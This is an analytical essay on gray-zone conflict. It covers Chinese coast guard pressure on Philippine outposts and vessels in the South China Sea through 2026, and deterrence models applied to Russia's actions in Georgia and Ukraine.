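The Philippines had tried a fait accompli of its own in 1999, when its navy deliberately ran an old landing ship, the Sierra Madre, aground on Second Thomas Shoal. A small detachment of marines has lived aboard since. They need food, water and materials to repair the rusting hull, so China can put pressure on the outpost without attacking it, by stopping the supply boats.

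The pressure varied for some years. In June 2022 the Chinese coast guard let a supply mission through on condition that it carried no construction materials, according to Philippine journalists on board, whose account appears in AMTI's *Three Rounds of Coercion in Philippine Waters* (2022). In August 2023 the coast guard fired water cannon at a resupply mission for the first time since November 2021, and one of the two supply boats failed to reach the shoal. Beijing said it had imposed "necessary controls" on boats that had entered its waters illegally, according to TRT World's *Philippines summons China envoy as tensions escalate over disputed waters*. In March 2024 a jet of water shattered a supply boat's windscreen, and the glass injured four Filipino sailors.

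The most violent clash came on 17 June 2024. Chinese coast guardsmen in small boats, some carrying knives and axes, rammed and boarded the Philippine inflatables and took equipment. A Philippine special forces soldier lost his thumb. China blamed a Philippine supply ship, saying it had ignored warnings and approached dangerously. In AMTI's view, no incident at Scarborough up to mid-2025 came as close to drawing in the United States under its defence treaty with the Philippines.

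Five weeks later, on 21 July, the two governments announced a provisional understanding about resupply. They didn't publish the text and immediately disagreed about its contents. Beijing said that Manila would give advance notice and allow on-site checks, but Manila denied agreeing to give notice. Supply missions still got through, and the Chinese coast guard's ship-days at the shoal (one ship present for one day) fell from 288 in 2024 to 131 in 2025.

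This is the clearest case in which the rivals backed away from an especially dangerous kind of confrontation. But AMTI's *China Coast Guard Patrols in 2024* concludes that much of the Chinese effort shifted to nearby Sabina Shoal, where a Philippine coast guard ship, the Teresa Magbanua, had been anchored since April to watch for signs of Chinese building. Chinese and Philippine vessels collided there on 19 August. Manila kept the grounded ship that the understanding covered, but in September it withdrew the Teresa Magbanua, which was not covered, after Chinese ships had made it hard to supply.

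### Scarborough becomes the centre

By then Scarborough was also becoming more dangerous. Chinese cutters began to intercept Philippine ships as they crossed the nine-dash line, up to 70 nautical miles east of the shoal. In August 2024 a Chinese fighter dropped flares in the path of a Philippine air force plane. *China's Expanding Control Over Scarborough Shoal* (Powell, May 2025) reported that Chinese ships routinely kept Philippine government vessels at least 25 nautical miles from the reef. Powell directs SeaLight, a group that tracks such activity.

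On 11 August 2025 a Chinese coast guard cutter chasing the Philippine patrol ship Suluan near the shoal hit a Chinese navy destroyer that had joined the chase. Philippine video showed the cutter's bow crushed. Manila said it had offered medical help and received no answer. China's coast guard said it had driven off Philippine ships that had intruded, and did not mention a collision. If the destroyer had hit the Suluan instead, a Chinese warship would have rammed a US ally's ship, probably without anyone in Beijing having decided on it.

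A month later, on 10 September, China declared a nature reserve at Scarborough. It covers about 8,700 acres on the north-eastern side and includes an area that Chinese clam harvesters had badly damaged, as AMTI's *Features* notes. A reserve needs wardens and scientific equipment, so it gives China civilian reasons to add things to the reef. Two buoys appeared in October. On 25 May 2026 Manila found a floating platform, six metres by six, inside the lagoon and protested. Chinese officials eventually called it a temporary research facility, and it was gone by 17 June. It is unclear whether the protest had anything to do with that. Calling the platform "temporary" gave China the same easy retreat as Schelling's intruder, since China could remove it without seeming to yield and bring another next year.

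### From July to December 2026

On 20 July 2026 a small boat from a Chinese cutter approached the Sierra Madre, and the marines launched rubber boats to drive it away. Manila says a Chinese crewman struck a Filipino serviceman on the head with a wooden baton. Anadolu's *China rejects Philippine assault allegations, says coast guard acted with 'maximum restraint'* (2026) also reports Beijing's account, that the rubber boats approached at high speed, tried to surround and ram the Chinese boat, and attacked first with paddles and poles. Both sides have video and agree that the men hit each other, but they dispute who started it.

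Three days later, on 23 July, Chinese cutters confronted two Philippine fisheries vessels near Scarborough. TAG24's *Water cannon attack* reported the Philippine coast guard's account that one cutter came within 50 metres of the Datu Dumangsil and fired water cannon for about two minutes. Half an hour later, by the same account, a second cutter crossed 500 metres ahead of the other Philippine vessel. The water hit the Datu Dumangsil only indirectly. The Chinese coast guard said the vessels had intruded and that it had tracked, blocked and expelled them, and called this "standard, professional and lawful". The measures it listed, as quoted in the press, did not include water cannon. The Straits Times' *China fires water cannon on Philippine ship at Scarborough Shoal, Manila says* (2026) notes that South-East Asian foreign ministers were meeting in Manila at the time and that China's foreign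 minister, Wang Yi, was attending. Wang had already warned the Philippines of "bitter consequences of its own making" if it sought to provoke China with outside support.

The collision of 18 September happened about six nautical miles from Sabina Shoal, which China calls Xianbin Jiao. The Philippine fisheries vessel Datu Magat Salamat was taking fuel to fishermen. In the Philippine account, a Chinese cutter passed ten metres behind it, returned nine minutes later and struck it, then passed behind it again, five metres away. The Maritime Executive's *Chinese Coast Guard Vessel Hits Philippine Supply Boat in Spratly Islands* (2026) reports bent and broken railings but no injuries. China's account, carried by Global Times, is that the Philippine vessel ignored repeated warnings, deliberately changed course and accelerated across the cutter's bow. The Philippine video doesn't establish which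 account is correct. It shows the Chinese ship near the stern and a crewman shouting "collision", but not the impact, according to Khaleej Times' *Philippines says Chinese ship 'rammed' government vessel in South China Sea* (2026).

On 8 October a serviceman on the Sierra Madre fell ill, and the Philippine coast guard sent the Cabra to fetch him. According to Daily Tribune's *China Coast Guard disrupts medical evacuation at Ayungin Shoal* (Ayungin is the Philippine name for Second Thomas), a Chinese cutter turned on its water cannon at 7:30 a.m. and came within 400 yards. The Cabra avoided the water, then waited for hours about 13 nautical miles from the shoal. Just before 1 p.m. the Chinese insisted on a meeting point further from the Sierra Madre than the one Manila had proposed. Small boats transferred the patient at about 3:15 p.m., with Chinese boats following, and he reached the Cabra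 shortly before 5 p.m. Three Chinese cutters, a militia vessel and a navy frigate were in the area.

The Maritime Executive's *China Coast Guard Uses Water Cannon During Philippine Medevac* reports that China's coast guard said it had "allowed" the evacuation on humanitarian grounds and given "necessary assistance". The Chinese and Philippine accounts mostly describe the same events, but Beijing says the patient left with China's permission. If Manila accepts that China may decide when and where a sick marine leaves the shoal, it concedes much of its own claim to the shoal. That seems to be one reason such encounters go on for hours over a few miles of water.

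The latest stand-off began on 26 November, when the Tan Suo Er Hao, a Chinese deep-sea research ship that carries submersibles, entered the Philippine exclusive economic zone off Ilocos Norte, in the far north of Luzon. Manila said it had received no request for permission, which the Law of the Sea convention requires for research in another state's zone. The Straits Times' *Philippines challenges Chinese vessel over ‘illegal’ survey off northern province* (2026) reported that the crew ignored radio challenges from a Philippine aircraft on 28 November. The Daily Tribune's *Chinese research vessel remains inside Philippine EEZ off Ilocos Norte* (2026) reported that the ship was still there on 1 December, 94 nautical miles offshore and moving at 2.5 knots. A Chinese cutter joined it two days later.

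On 5 December the Teresa Magbanua, which had left Sabina two years earlier, went to challenge the survey. The Chinese cutter fired water cannon at it twice that day and crossed its bow at least eleven times in under two hours before the second firing. These details come from the Philippine coast guard, as reported in HeadTopics' *China Coast Guard Fires Water Cannons at Philippine Ship BRP Teresa Magbanua* (2026), a digest of press reports. The Philippine crew reported no injuries and did not use force. The Chinese embassy had not answered reporters' questions about the research ship, so the Philippine account of this incident is the only one.

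Philippine ships can also be forceful. Around 1 October, the Teresa Magbanua came within 100 yards of another Chinese survey ship, the Jia Hai Ke 7, off the northern province of Batanes, and sent an inflatable boat to circle it. *Philippines sends largest ship, aircraft to drive away Chinese vessel* (Corrales, 2026) reported the Philippine claim that this forced the survey ship from its position, even though a Chinese cutter had come to shield it. The Tan Suo Er Hao's escort in December may have been a response to that success.

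### Has restraint worn away?

The patrol figures come from AMTI, which counts Chinese cutters by the signals that ships broadcast to avoid collisions. Crews sometimes switch these off and receivers miss some, so the counts are minimums. AMTI's *Eyes on the Prize* compares ship-days at six places:

| Place | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Scarborough Shoal | 516 | 1,099 |
| Sabina Shoal | 139 | 405 |
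| Luconia Shoals, off Malaysia | 364 | 257 |
| South-western edge of the nine-dash line | 351 | 240 |
| Second Thomas Shoal | 288 | 131 |
| Thitu Island, which the Philippines holds | 281 | 51 |
| All six | 1,939 | 2,183 |

The total rose by about an eighth, but most of that growth disappears over a longer period. AMTI's *Flooding the Zone* gave 1,703 ship-days for 2022 and its *Control by Patrol* gave 1,652 for 2023, but these cover five places and leave out Sabina. Without Sabina, the figures are 1,800 for 2024 and 1,778 for 2025. Up to 2025, China was sending somewhat more cutters into the South China Sea but mainly moving them to Scarborough and Sabina from Second Thomas, Thitu, and Vietnamese and Malaysian waters.

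The first half of 2026 was different. AMTI's *Occupational Risk* (2026) counts 933 ship-days at Scarborough alone, or 156 a month, up from 90 a month in the first half of 2025. If the second half of the year matched it, the shoal had more ship-days in 2026 than those five places together in any of the previous four years. Some earlier growth at Scarborough was probably due to better signal data, as AMTI thought was the case for the rise from 376 ship-days in 2023 to 516 in 2024. But the increases since then look too large to be explained that way.

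Encounters have also become more frequent. Chinese and Philippine government ships met near Scarborough on about 12 days a month between August 2024 and May 2025, and on about 19 days a month in the first half of 2026. The Philippines contributed to the rise by increasing its patrols from 30 to 43 ship-days a month, when it could have cut them to avoid incidents. Some of the rise is therefore evidence of Philippine resistance as much as of Chinese pressure.

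Severity is harder to judge. The worst injury was the thumb lost in June 2024. The Maritime Executive's *China Coast Guardsman Hits Philippine Sailor in the Head in Latest Clash* (2026) reports that the Chinese coast guard sent boats with mounted machine guns to Second Thomas Shoal in 2025, and the baton blow followed a year later. In 2023, reporters noted that a use of water cannon was the first in 21 months. In 2026, water cannon were used in July, October and December, in three different places. So the acts have not become steadily more violent, but acts that were once unusual have become ordinary.

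China's reach has clearly widened. Confrontations once centred on supply runs to one grounded ship, but now take place across the approaches to Scarborough Shoal, around Sabina Shoal and off northern Luzon. AMTI also reports unprecedented Chinese survey and law enforcement operations in the Philippine Sea, east of the Philippines, after Japan and the Philippines announced in May 2026 that they would negotiate a maritime boundary.

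Manila responds to most of these acts by sending ships and aircraft, protesting, and, as a matter of policy, publishing video. The important exception is energy. After a Chinese cutter shadowed a survey vessel at Reed Bank in April 2022, the Philippines stopped exploring there, and AMTI noted at the end of 2024 that it still hadn't resumed drilling. China's repeated use of water cannon at Second Thomas had not won a similar concession.

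In the South China Sea, the upper limit that still holds is the use of lethal weapons. Lesser force by uniformed men is already common, as Chinese coast guardsmen have rammed and boarded Philippine boats and clubbed servicemen. Neither government has reported a death or a gunshot in any of these clashes, although China did not say what happened to the crew of the cutter that hit its destroyer. China has also stopped short of forcing out the Philippine marines at Second Thomas Shoal and of building anything permanent at Scarborough Shoal.

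Control of the disputed features has also changed little. China has its seven Spratly bases, all of the Paracels, and Scarborough, where it has no outpost. In 2018 the Philippines held nine features in the Spratlys and Vietnam had built on 21, according to Viray's *Philippines-controlled reefs in Spratlys bare compared to those of China, Vietnam* (2018). The Philippines still has the Sierra Madre. The features have changed much more in size than in ownership. AMTI's *Keeping Score* (2026) puts China's artificial land at about 5,460 acres and Vietnam's at about 2,771, of which 534 were added in the past year.

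The limit has held, but competition below it is only partly bounded. It has become more frequent around the Philippines and spread to new waters, and methods that were once rare are now routine. The exception is Second Thomas Shoal, where Chinese patrols fell by more than half from 2024 to 2025 after the understanding on resupply, and two years passed before anyone was hurt in a clash there again.

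### Why there has been no shooting

The obvious explanation for China's restraint is the 1951 defence treaty between the United States and the Philippines, since killing a Filipino sailor could bring the United States into the conflict. The June 2024 clash, which came closest to invoking the treaty, fits this explanation because it led to an understanding between China and the Philippines within weeks. China's earlier use of force against Vietnamese troops fits too. It took the western Paracels from South Vietnam in a naval battle in 1974 and killed more than 60 Vietnamese at Johnson Reef in the Spratlys in 1988, and in neither case did a defence treaty oblige Washington to respond.

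China has not attacked a Vietnamese garrison since 1988, even though Vietnam still has no defense treaty with the United States and has been rapidly enlarging its islands. Malaysia has no such treaty either, and China reduced its patrols near Malaysian gas fields in 2025. China pushes hardest against the Philippines, which the United States has promised to defend. The treaty's deterrent effect may well explain why Chinese crews use batons and water cannon instead of guns, but it can't explain why they turn up at Scarborough Shoal rather than at a Vietnamese reef. Perhaps the alliance itself attracts the pressure, since every Philippine retreat also casts doubt on the American promise.

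A different explanation is that China has no need to shoot because patience is working. Scarborough supports this well. A few Chinese ships first refused to leave, and by 2026 China had a nature reserve, buoys and a perimeter of cutters some 30 nautical miles from the reef. No single step seemed worth a war to anyone else. Patience has brought China much less elsewhere. At the end of 2024, AMTI found that Vietnam, Malaysia and Indonesia showed no sign of stopping their oil and gas projects despite years of Chinese patrols. Mazarr expected that a government frustrated in this way might eventually escalate past the gray zone, but China has so far responded by sending its cutters to places where they achieve more.

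The third possibility is that Beijing fears diplomatic damage. It presents its cutters as police in Chinese waters, and police who shot foreign sailors would be hard to defend in South-East Asia. Violence also appears to have pushed the Philippines towards the United States under President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. Yet a Chinese crew fired water cannon while Wang Yi was in Manila meeting the region's ministers. In October 2026 China's ambassador told Filipino journalists that his country could "easily win" if it used force, though it preferred peace, and Marcos said he would summon him. The embassy then accused the Philippine foreign ministry of overinterpreting the ambassador, according to Daily Tribune's *Chinese embassy slams DFA for 'overinterpretation' of envoy's 'use of force' remarks* (2026). A government that put diplomacy first would probably have avoided both the water cannon and the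 remark, so if fear of diplomatic damage restrains China at all, it does so only at a much higher level of violence.

China's recent building may help separate these explanations. In October 2025 it began dredging at Antelope Reef in the Paracels, its first significant island building since 2017, and within months it had created about 1,490 acres of new land, according to AMTI's *Antelope Reef Could Now Be the Largest Island* (2026). AMTI thinks the message was perhaps meant mostly for Vietnam, which also claims the reef. China values Vietnam's goodwill, but the risk of losing it didn't prevent the dredging. At Scarborough, which matters more for the contest with Manila and where China could probably dredge just as easily, it has installed only floating objects. The most natural reading is that the American treaty, or at least uncertainty about it, deters China from building there. China's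 slow success then makes that limit easier for Beijing to accept.

Second Thomas Shoal may test this before Scarborough does. China benefits from waiting there as long as it can stop Manila from rebuilding the Sierra Madre, because the ship will eventually become uninhabitable. Before then the Philippines will have to abandon the shoal, repair the hull with materials that China has tried to keep out, or put something new in its place. If it repairs or replaces the ship, China would have to choose between letting the outpost become permanent and using more dangerous means than it has so far to stop it.

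## Is conflict short of war a sign that deterrence works, and what does Ukraine show?

The absence of gunfire in the South China Sea can be interpreted as a failure of American deterrence, because China is pushing a US ally out of its own fishing waters with few consequences, or as a success, because China would otherwise have gone further. If deterrence has failed, the defender should get better at stopping small acts. If it has worked, China is using small acts in place of larger aggression, and a defender who keeps China from gaining by them may provoke the larger aggression.

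In *The Shadow of Deterrence* (2024), the American political scientists J. Andres Gannon, Erik Gartzke, Jon Lindsay and Peter Schram tried to find out which reading fits Russia. They built a formal model that allows for both, then compared its predictions with Russian activity since the 1990s.

### First choice or second best

Simple theories of deterrence treat aggression as a yes-or-no decision. In gray-zone competition, the challenger also decides how hard to attack, anywhere from hacking a ministry to sending in tanks, and the defender may respond by escalating to war. The challenger may stay in the gray zone for either of two reasons. It may prefer low-level aggression because that achieves a lot with little effort, in which case it would act the same way even if the victim had no backers. Or it may prefer a quick, open attack but fear the response, which makes the gray zone its second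 choice.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that sending disguised troops is worth 3 to a challenger on balance and an open invasion is worth 6. A protector then hints that it might intervene against an invasion, which adds a 10 per cent chance of a wider war in which the challenger would lose 100. The invasion is now worth 6 − 10, or −4, so the challenger sends disguised troops instead. For a challenger with a weaker army, an open invasion might be worth only 2, and it would send disguised troops even if there were no protector. Anyone who sees only the disguised troops can't tell which kind of challenger sent them.

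*Rethinking Deterrence in Gray Zone Conflict*, a research summary by Delafield, Fishbein and colleagues (2022), describes a way to tell whether deterrence is keeping a conflict short of war. The test compares a challenger's acts in places where the risk of war differs. If the acts are milder where the risk is greater, the defender is deterring the challenger to some degree. If they are the same everywhere, it probably isn't.

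A 2024 article compiled 82 Russian interventions between 1994 and 2018 and found them less intense against NATO members. Russia was prepared to use special forces in countries whose deterrent threat was weak, but shifted to cyberattacks and election interference where the threat was strong. The article claims only that NATO's threat appears to restrain Russia "in part".

That caution is justified, because countries did not join NATO at random. The newer members differ from Ukraine and Georgia in ways that could explain milder Russian interventions even without the alliance. Pettyjohn and Wasser (2020) found that Russian gray-zone tactics depend heavily on the target and work best where the state is already fragile or its people polarized. A stable, prosperous Estonia would offer Russia fewer openings than a divided Ukraine even if neither belonged to an alliance. However, Pettyjohn and Wasser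 concluded that NATO could deter the more serious kinds of Russian aggression but could not make Russia stop its "everyday" tactics.

### Estonia, Georgia and Crimea

Delafield and colleagues compare three cases to strengthen the argument. Estonia joined NATO in 2004. In 2007 it removed a Soviet-era statue, and attackers flooded Estonian servers with traffic until they stopped responding. The scholars attribute the attacks to Russia and consider them a low-level form of Russian aggression, because Estonia's own police could deal with them.

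In Georgia, Russia went to the other extreme, using massed conventional weapons and making no attempt to hide who its troops were. In April 2008 NATO said that Georgia would one day become a member, but gave it no date and no protection. That August Russian troops fought in two breakaway regions, South Ossetia and Abkhazia. Russia still had over 10,000 troops there in early 2022.

Ukraine in 2014 falls between the two. Russian soldiers without insignia, the "little green men", occupied Crimea, and Moscow then backed separatists in the Donbas, Ukraine's industrial east. Crimea contains Sevastopol, the home port of Russia's Black Sea Fleet, so Russia had more at stake there than in Georgia, yet it used less force. Delafield and colleagues think this is because Ukraine borders Poland and Hungary and therefore mattered more to NATO.

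That ranking is the weakest part of the argument. NATO had made Ukraine and Georgia the same vague promise at the same summit, and had no obligation to defend either. Ukraine also had about ten times Georgia's population, which would have made an open invasion far harder whatever NATO did. In Crimea, Russia already had troops at its naval base and met almost no resistance, so disguised soldiers may have been its first choice. In Georgia, open fighting began with a Georgian assault on the capital of South Ossetia, which gave Moscow an excuse to intervene openly. It had no such excuse in Ukraine.

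The course of the fighting in the Donbas also seems to have influenced how much force Russia used. In August 2014, when Ukraine's army was close to defeating the separatists, Russia sent regular units across the border and denied it. It used more force because its proxies were losing, and nothing about NATO had changed.

The denials are better evidence of restraint. In *Why Did Russia Escalate Its Gray Zone Conflict in Ukraine?*, published five weeks before the full invasion, Gannon, Gartzke and colleagues (2022) argue that Russia's disguise was so thin that it can hardly have been meant to hide anything. They think it was meant to give American and European leaders a pretext for doing nothing. Moscow would have needed to give them one only if it thought they might otherwise act, although it may have feared sanctions rather than war.

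The contrast between NATO members and other countries is better supported than any ranking among the others. Russia has openly invaded two neighbours outside the alliance and no country inside it. The data end in 2018, and the years since are a harder test. Much of the weaponry that kills Russian soldiers has reached Ukraine through NATO countries since February 2022, which gives Moscow a strong reason to bomb depots and railways in those countries. It has used sabotage against Europe instead. Even so, *Russia and China in the Gray Zone* (Tabatabai 2025) reports that by late 2025 Russian pressure on NATO members had reached levels that European officials called "unprecedented" since the Cold War. Harvard's Belfer Center forecast that Russia would probably go as far as a limited incursion into NATO territory within three years as the United States became a less reliable ally. Such an incursion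 would support the view that deterrence had kept Russia's actions short of war, because Russia would have acted more boldly once the threat of retaliation weakened.

### When better defence backfires

If a challenger stays in the gray zone only because it fears a wider war, making the gray zone less rewarding may not make it give up. In the invented example, disguised troops were worth 3 to the challenger. Suppose the victim learns to fight them, and their value falls to 1. As long as the protector's threat keeps the value of an invasion at −4, the challenger has no better option than disguised troops, and it will give up altogether if the victim improves a little more. But if the protector is half-hearted, so that the risk of a wider war is only 4 per cent, an invasion is worth 2. The challenger preferred disguised troops when they were worth 3, but now that they are worth only 1, it invades.

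In the 2024 model, better gray-zone capabilities can therefore bring peace under a strong threat but provoke the challenger to escalate to war under a weak one. Delafield and colleagues conclude that NATO should improve at every level of conflict, so that a challenger that does badly at one level can't do better by moving up. In their January 2022 article, Gannon and colleagues suggest that tolerating gray-zone conflict may sometimes be prudent because it relieves pressure without war. A defender that wants to deny its rival any gains should oppose such acts vigorously, but it should also prepare for a conventional war.

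Schram had reached related results by studying a state that fears a rival's growth. He calls its low-level attacks "hassling", limited force that weakens the rising rival so that the two can go on bargaining. *Hassling* (Schram 2021) shows that such attacks, which many scholars and officials regard as destabilising, can avert a preventive war, which a state starts now because it expects to be weaker later. His cases are Israel's air strike on a Syrian nuclear reactor in 2007, American operations in Iraq between 1991 and 2003, and Russia's operations in Ukraine from 2014. *Hassling as Money Burning* gives a different reason why hassling can avert war. Low-level fighting that would continue even after a big war makes victory worth less, so the declining state has less reason to start that war.

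But skill at hassling can also cause trouble. In Schram (2020), in *When Deterrence Fails*, a rising state decides how much to invest in its future strength, for example in a nuclear programme. Its rival can accept this, go to war at once, or hassle. An investment of t raises the riser's chance of winning a later war by t, and hassling of amount h lowers it by h. Hassling costs the rival h²/F, where F is its skill. It does best to choose h = F/2, which takes F/2 off the riser's strength at a cost of F/4 and so leaves a net benefit of F/4. The rival will therefore put up with the investment, and hassle instead of going to war, as long as

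t ≤ ω_A + ω_D + F/4

where ω_A and ω_D are the two sides' costs of war. The more skilful the hassler, the larger the investment it will tolerate.

The riser doesn't know exactly how skilful its rival is. This example uses Schram's formulas with illustrative values. A war would reduce each side's payoff by 0.1, and the riser would start with an even chance of winning. The riser thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that its rival is highly skilled and a 20 per cent chance that it is only moderately skilled. It can invest cautiously, in which case neither type of rival would fight, or boldly, in which case a moderately skilled rival would. The rival then openly upgrades its drones and missiles.

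| | Rival's skill, moderate or high | Riser's payoff from cautious investment | Riser's payoff from bold investment | Chance of war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the upgrade | 0.20 or 0.30 | 0.510 | 0.500 | 0 |
| After the upgrade | 0.22 or 0.42 | 0.465 | 0.476 | 20 per cent |

Before the upgrade, the riser does slightly better by investing cautiously. Afterwards, a highly skilled rival would hassle the riser's programme so effectively that a cautious investment would achieve little, but it would also tolerate a much larger investment. The riser therefore gambles on the larger investment, which brings a one-in-five chance of war. The upgrade leaves both sides worse off, because the riser expects less than before and a highly skilled rival now does no better than it would by going to war.

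Schram calls this emboldening and thinks it may help to explain Saddam Hussein's behaviour before the American invasion of 2003. In 1998 the United States had responded to Iraq's obstruction of weapons inspectors with four days of bombing. Saddam may therefore have expected more bombing when he obstructed inspectors again, but this time the United States ended his regime. His behaviour also had other causes, such as the worry that inspectors would pass military secrets to his enemies. Schram finds that better hassling can also backfire when a state improves its capability publicly, because the state can become so predictable that it can no longer bluff about going to war.

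Under the formula, Ukrainian resistance could have made war more likely. Russia was the hassling state, and Ukraine's growing army and Western ties were the investment. As Ukrainians learned to fight the separatists and block Russian influence, Russia's effective skill, F, fell, and so did the amount of Ukrainian growth Russia would tolerate before it preferred war. Moscow might then go to war over ties with the West that it had tolerated a few years earlier.

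### What nuclear weapons change

The stability-instability paradox is the idea that safety from nuclear war can make smaller conflicts more likely. If both sides are confident that neither will start a nuclear war, each can use limited force with less fear of escalation. The idea is usually credited to Glenn Snyder, who wrote about it in 1965.

Russia's invasion of Ukraine shows that deterrence can prevent a war between nuclear powers while leaving room for a large conventional one. According to Stein (2023), Russia held previously planned exercises of its nuclear launch systems a week before it attacked. As the invasion began, Putin warned any country that stood in Russia's way of consequences "such as they have never seen in their history". President Biden wanted to help Ukraine defend itself but was determined to avoid a war between NATO and Russia, which he feared could become a third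 world war. Russia could commit nearly all its army to Ukraine because the United States, the strongest outside power, had ruled out fighting.

Schram (2025), in *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance*, supports part of the paradox and qualifies the rest. In his model no government starts a nuclear war deliberately over an issue that doesn't threaten its existence. The danger comes from accidents, misread warnings and officers who exceed their orders, and it grows the longer a war lasts. Wars between equals last longest. If p is the defender's chance of winning, the war ends conventionally at a rate of α/(p(1 − p)) and ends in a nuclear exchange at a rate of n. The chance that it turns nuclear is

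n / (n + α/(p(1 − p)))

With α at 0.25 and n at 0.01, the chance is about 1 per cent when the sides are equal and below 0.4 per cent when one side has a 90 per cent chance of winning.

A government that worries about nuclear accidents may therefore commit less force, but it may also commit much more, to finish quickly. Schram's example is Hungary in 1956. Soviet leaders thought the uprising might lead to a confrontation with the West, and they sent 30,000 troops to surround Budapest and crushed the uprising in about eight days. This is a reason to doubt that nuclear rivals will always fight with restraint. The advance on Kyiv in 2022 looks like an attempt at a similarly quick victory. It failed within weeks, and the war that followed was long and fairly even, which is the most dangerous kind in this model.

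Nuclear risk can also weaken a protector's ability to deter an attack, because the protector must be willing to fight and the chance of a nuclear accident makes fighting less attractive. Where both sides care little about a place, the protector may need larger conventional forces to be willing to fight at all. Where only the challenger cares a great deal, the protector may give way. Washington did so with its own troops before Russia invaded Ukraine, when the Biden administration signalled that it would respond with overwhelming sanctions but would not send large numbers of troops.

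Instead the West armed Ukraine. Kenkel and Schram (2024), in *Mechanism Design Goes to Nuclear War*, use this to criticise the usual picture of a nuclear crisis as a contest of nerves, in which each side raises the risk of disaster until the other backs down. They argue that Western governments did not expect Russia to back down, but thought the weapons were useful enough in themselves to justify the risk.

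A state's resolve can be hard to judge from its conduct. In a contest of nerves, the more resolved side takes greater risks. But a state that is better prepared for a big war may also be better at limited measures. In one of Kenkel and Schram's worked examples, the more resolved defender chooses a measure with a 5 per cent risk of war because it can carry it out easily. The less resolved defender finds that measure so burdensome that it chooses one with a 20 per cent risk. Mild action can be a sign of weakness, restraint, or a capable state that doesn't need to do more.

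### Why Russia gave up on the gray zone in 2022

In early December 2021, American intelligence officials said Russia was planning an offensive with up to 175,000 troops. In January 2022, Gannon and colleagues explained the threat of invasion by arguing that Russia was doing badly in the gray zone. In their account, Russian-backed separatists were gradually losing, cyberattacks had had little effect on the battlefield, and subversion had not weakened Ukraine politically. Ukraine had moved closer to the West, and the United States had given it $2.5 billion in defensive aid since 2014, including more than $400 million in 2021 alone. Russia could accept its loss of influence, carry on with a campaign that would eventually fail, or invade.

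The political part of this account is convincing. By taking Crimea and part of the Donbas, Russia turned most of the rest of Ukraine against it. Moscow seems to have overestimated how many Russian-speaking Ukrainians felt attached to Russia rather than to Ukraine. The military part is less convincing, because the front line in the Donbas had hardly moved since early 2015 and Russia was not about to lose anything it held. Gannon and colleagues explain well why Moscow was dissatisfied, but a government that cared only about its existing gains could have carried on as before and kept them for years with little difficulty.

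In *Putin's Preventive War* (2025), the MIT political scientist Barry Posen suggests why Putin did not wait. He compares the invasion of Ukraine with China's intervention in Korea in 1950 and Israel's attack on Egypt in 1956, which was meant to forestall a huge delivery of Soviet-bloc tanks and aircraft. A declining state is most tempted to attack when it also sees a brief opportunity, and Posen thinks Putin probably saw one. Putin feared Ukraine's growing military ties with NATO, which the journal International Security, in an interview with Posen, described as at least part of the motive.

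Russia's demands that winter fit this explanation, since the most important was a halt to NATO's expansion. According to an analysis carried by Russia Matters, a Harvard project on relations with Russia, Moscow probably acted preventively in 2014 as well, and those attacks sped up the integration it was trying to stop. If so, Russia's limited aggression in 2014 created much of the threat it later cited to justify its larger attack.

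But Ukraine was nowhere near joining NATO in 2022, fourteen years after the alliance promised it membership, and Gannon and colleagues noted that NATO had no interest in expanding there. Finland did join, in April 2023, adding some 1,300 kilometres to the alliance's border with Russia, and Moscow did not attack it. Russia's army was busy in Ukraine by then, and Finland had Western assurances of support while it waited to join, but a government that regarded NATO on its border as intolerable would probably have reacted more strongly. Russia also declared in September 2022 that it had annexed four more Ukrainian regions, which it didn't need to do to keep Ukraine out of NATO.

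Many officials in eastern Europe draw a simpler lesson, that Russia kept going because no one had stopped it. Olink (2025), writing for Finabel, a European organisation for army cooperation, assumes that repeated responses, and their firmness, shape what an adversary expects next time. On that assumption, weak responses to the 2008 war in Georgia would have encouraged the attack on Crimea, and weak sanctions after Crimea would have encouraged the 2022 invasion of Ukraine.

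The sequence from 2014 to 2022 fits this view well, but the earlier sequence fits only partly. After getting away with open war in Georgia, Russia should have been bolder in Ukraine. Its aims were bolder, since it annexed Crimea outright but had only recognised Georgia's breakaway regions as independent states, but its methods were more cautious. The Western response after 2014 was not negligible either, since it included the aid and training that made the Donbas campaign unrewarding.

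Defense Priorities, a think tank that favours American restraint, argues that Washington had given Ukraine false hope of protection since 2008 and so encouraged Kyiv to take risks with Russia. This argument and Olink's seem opposed, but both are consistent with the West having offered Ukraine more than it would fight for. American aid was large enough to alarm Moscow but too small to deter it, and Russia Matters suggests that after 2014 no amount of aid may have been able to deter Russia without also threatening it. This corresponds to the protector with a 4 per cent threat in the invented example.

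All of these accounts leave out Putin, who made the decision to invade. In *Russia's Invasion of Ukraine*, a scholars' forum, Rhamey, Lanoszka and colleagues note that much of the debate has focused on international causes, such as NATO expansion and Russia's wish to regain its status, and argue for considering domestic politics too. In July 2021 Putin published an essay claiming that Russians and Ukrainians were one people. His stated war aims changed repeatedly. According to CNA, an American research organisation, he spoke first of "denazifying" Ukraine, later of ensuring its neutrality, and in July 2022 of liberating the Donbas. These changes make his statements poor evidence of what he wanted, but the annexations suggest that he wanted to own Ukrainian land for reasons beyond security.

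Putin also misjudged how hard the invasion would be. A force of up to 175,000 was small for occupying a country of some 40 million people, and the plan to take Kyiv at once makes sense only if Moscow expected little resistance. That error probably mattered more than any other cause. Frustration in the Donbas and fear of Ukraine's future ties to NATO gave him reasons to want more than the gray zone. But in the invented example's terms, he thought the invasion was worth 2, and it turned out to be worth far less than zero. A leader with the same grievances and an accurate forecast would probably have continued the limited campaign.

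The January 2022 article by Gannon and colleagues holds up best on the danger of escalation. They argued that failure in the gray zone was pushing Putin towards open war, when many observers still thought the gray zone suited Russia so well that it had no need to invade. They also argued that the mobilisation itself was dangerous, because the troops that made Putin's threat credible also made an invasion easier. But they did not predict the invasion, and wrote that it was unclear whether the mobilisation was a bluff.

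Their other expectations were less accurate. They thought Ukraine's army would be overwhelmed without substantial outside support, but it stopped the advance on Kyiv before most of the heavy Western weapons arrived. They hoped a quiet agreement to leave Ukraine out of NATO might satisfy Moscow, which Russia's later annexations make doubtful. They also thought that if war came, Putin might choose a limited one to save face.

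The invasion can't confirm the causal claim. It came after Ukraine had improved at gray-zone conflict, as the backfire result requires, but also after Ukraine had moved closer to NATO and Russia had found years of sanctions bearable, and Russia's leader thought Kyiv would fall quickly. Without aid to Ukraine, Russia might have found its limited campaign rewarding enough to continue, or it might have found an even weaker Ukraine easier to invade. The anti-tank missiles that made the gray zone less attractive to Moscow also helped stop its columns outside Kyiv.

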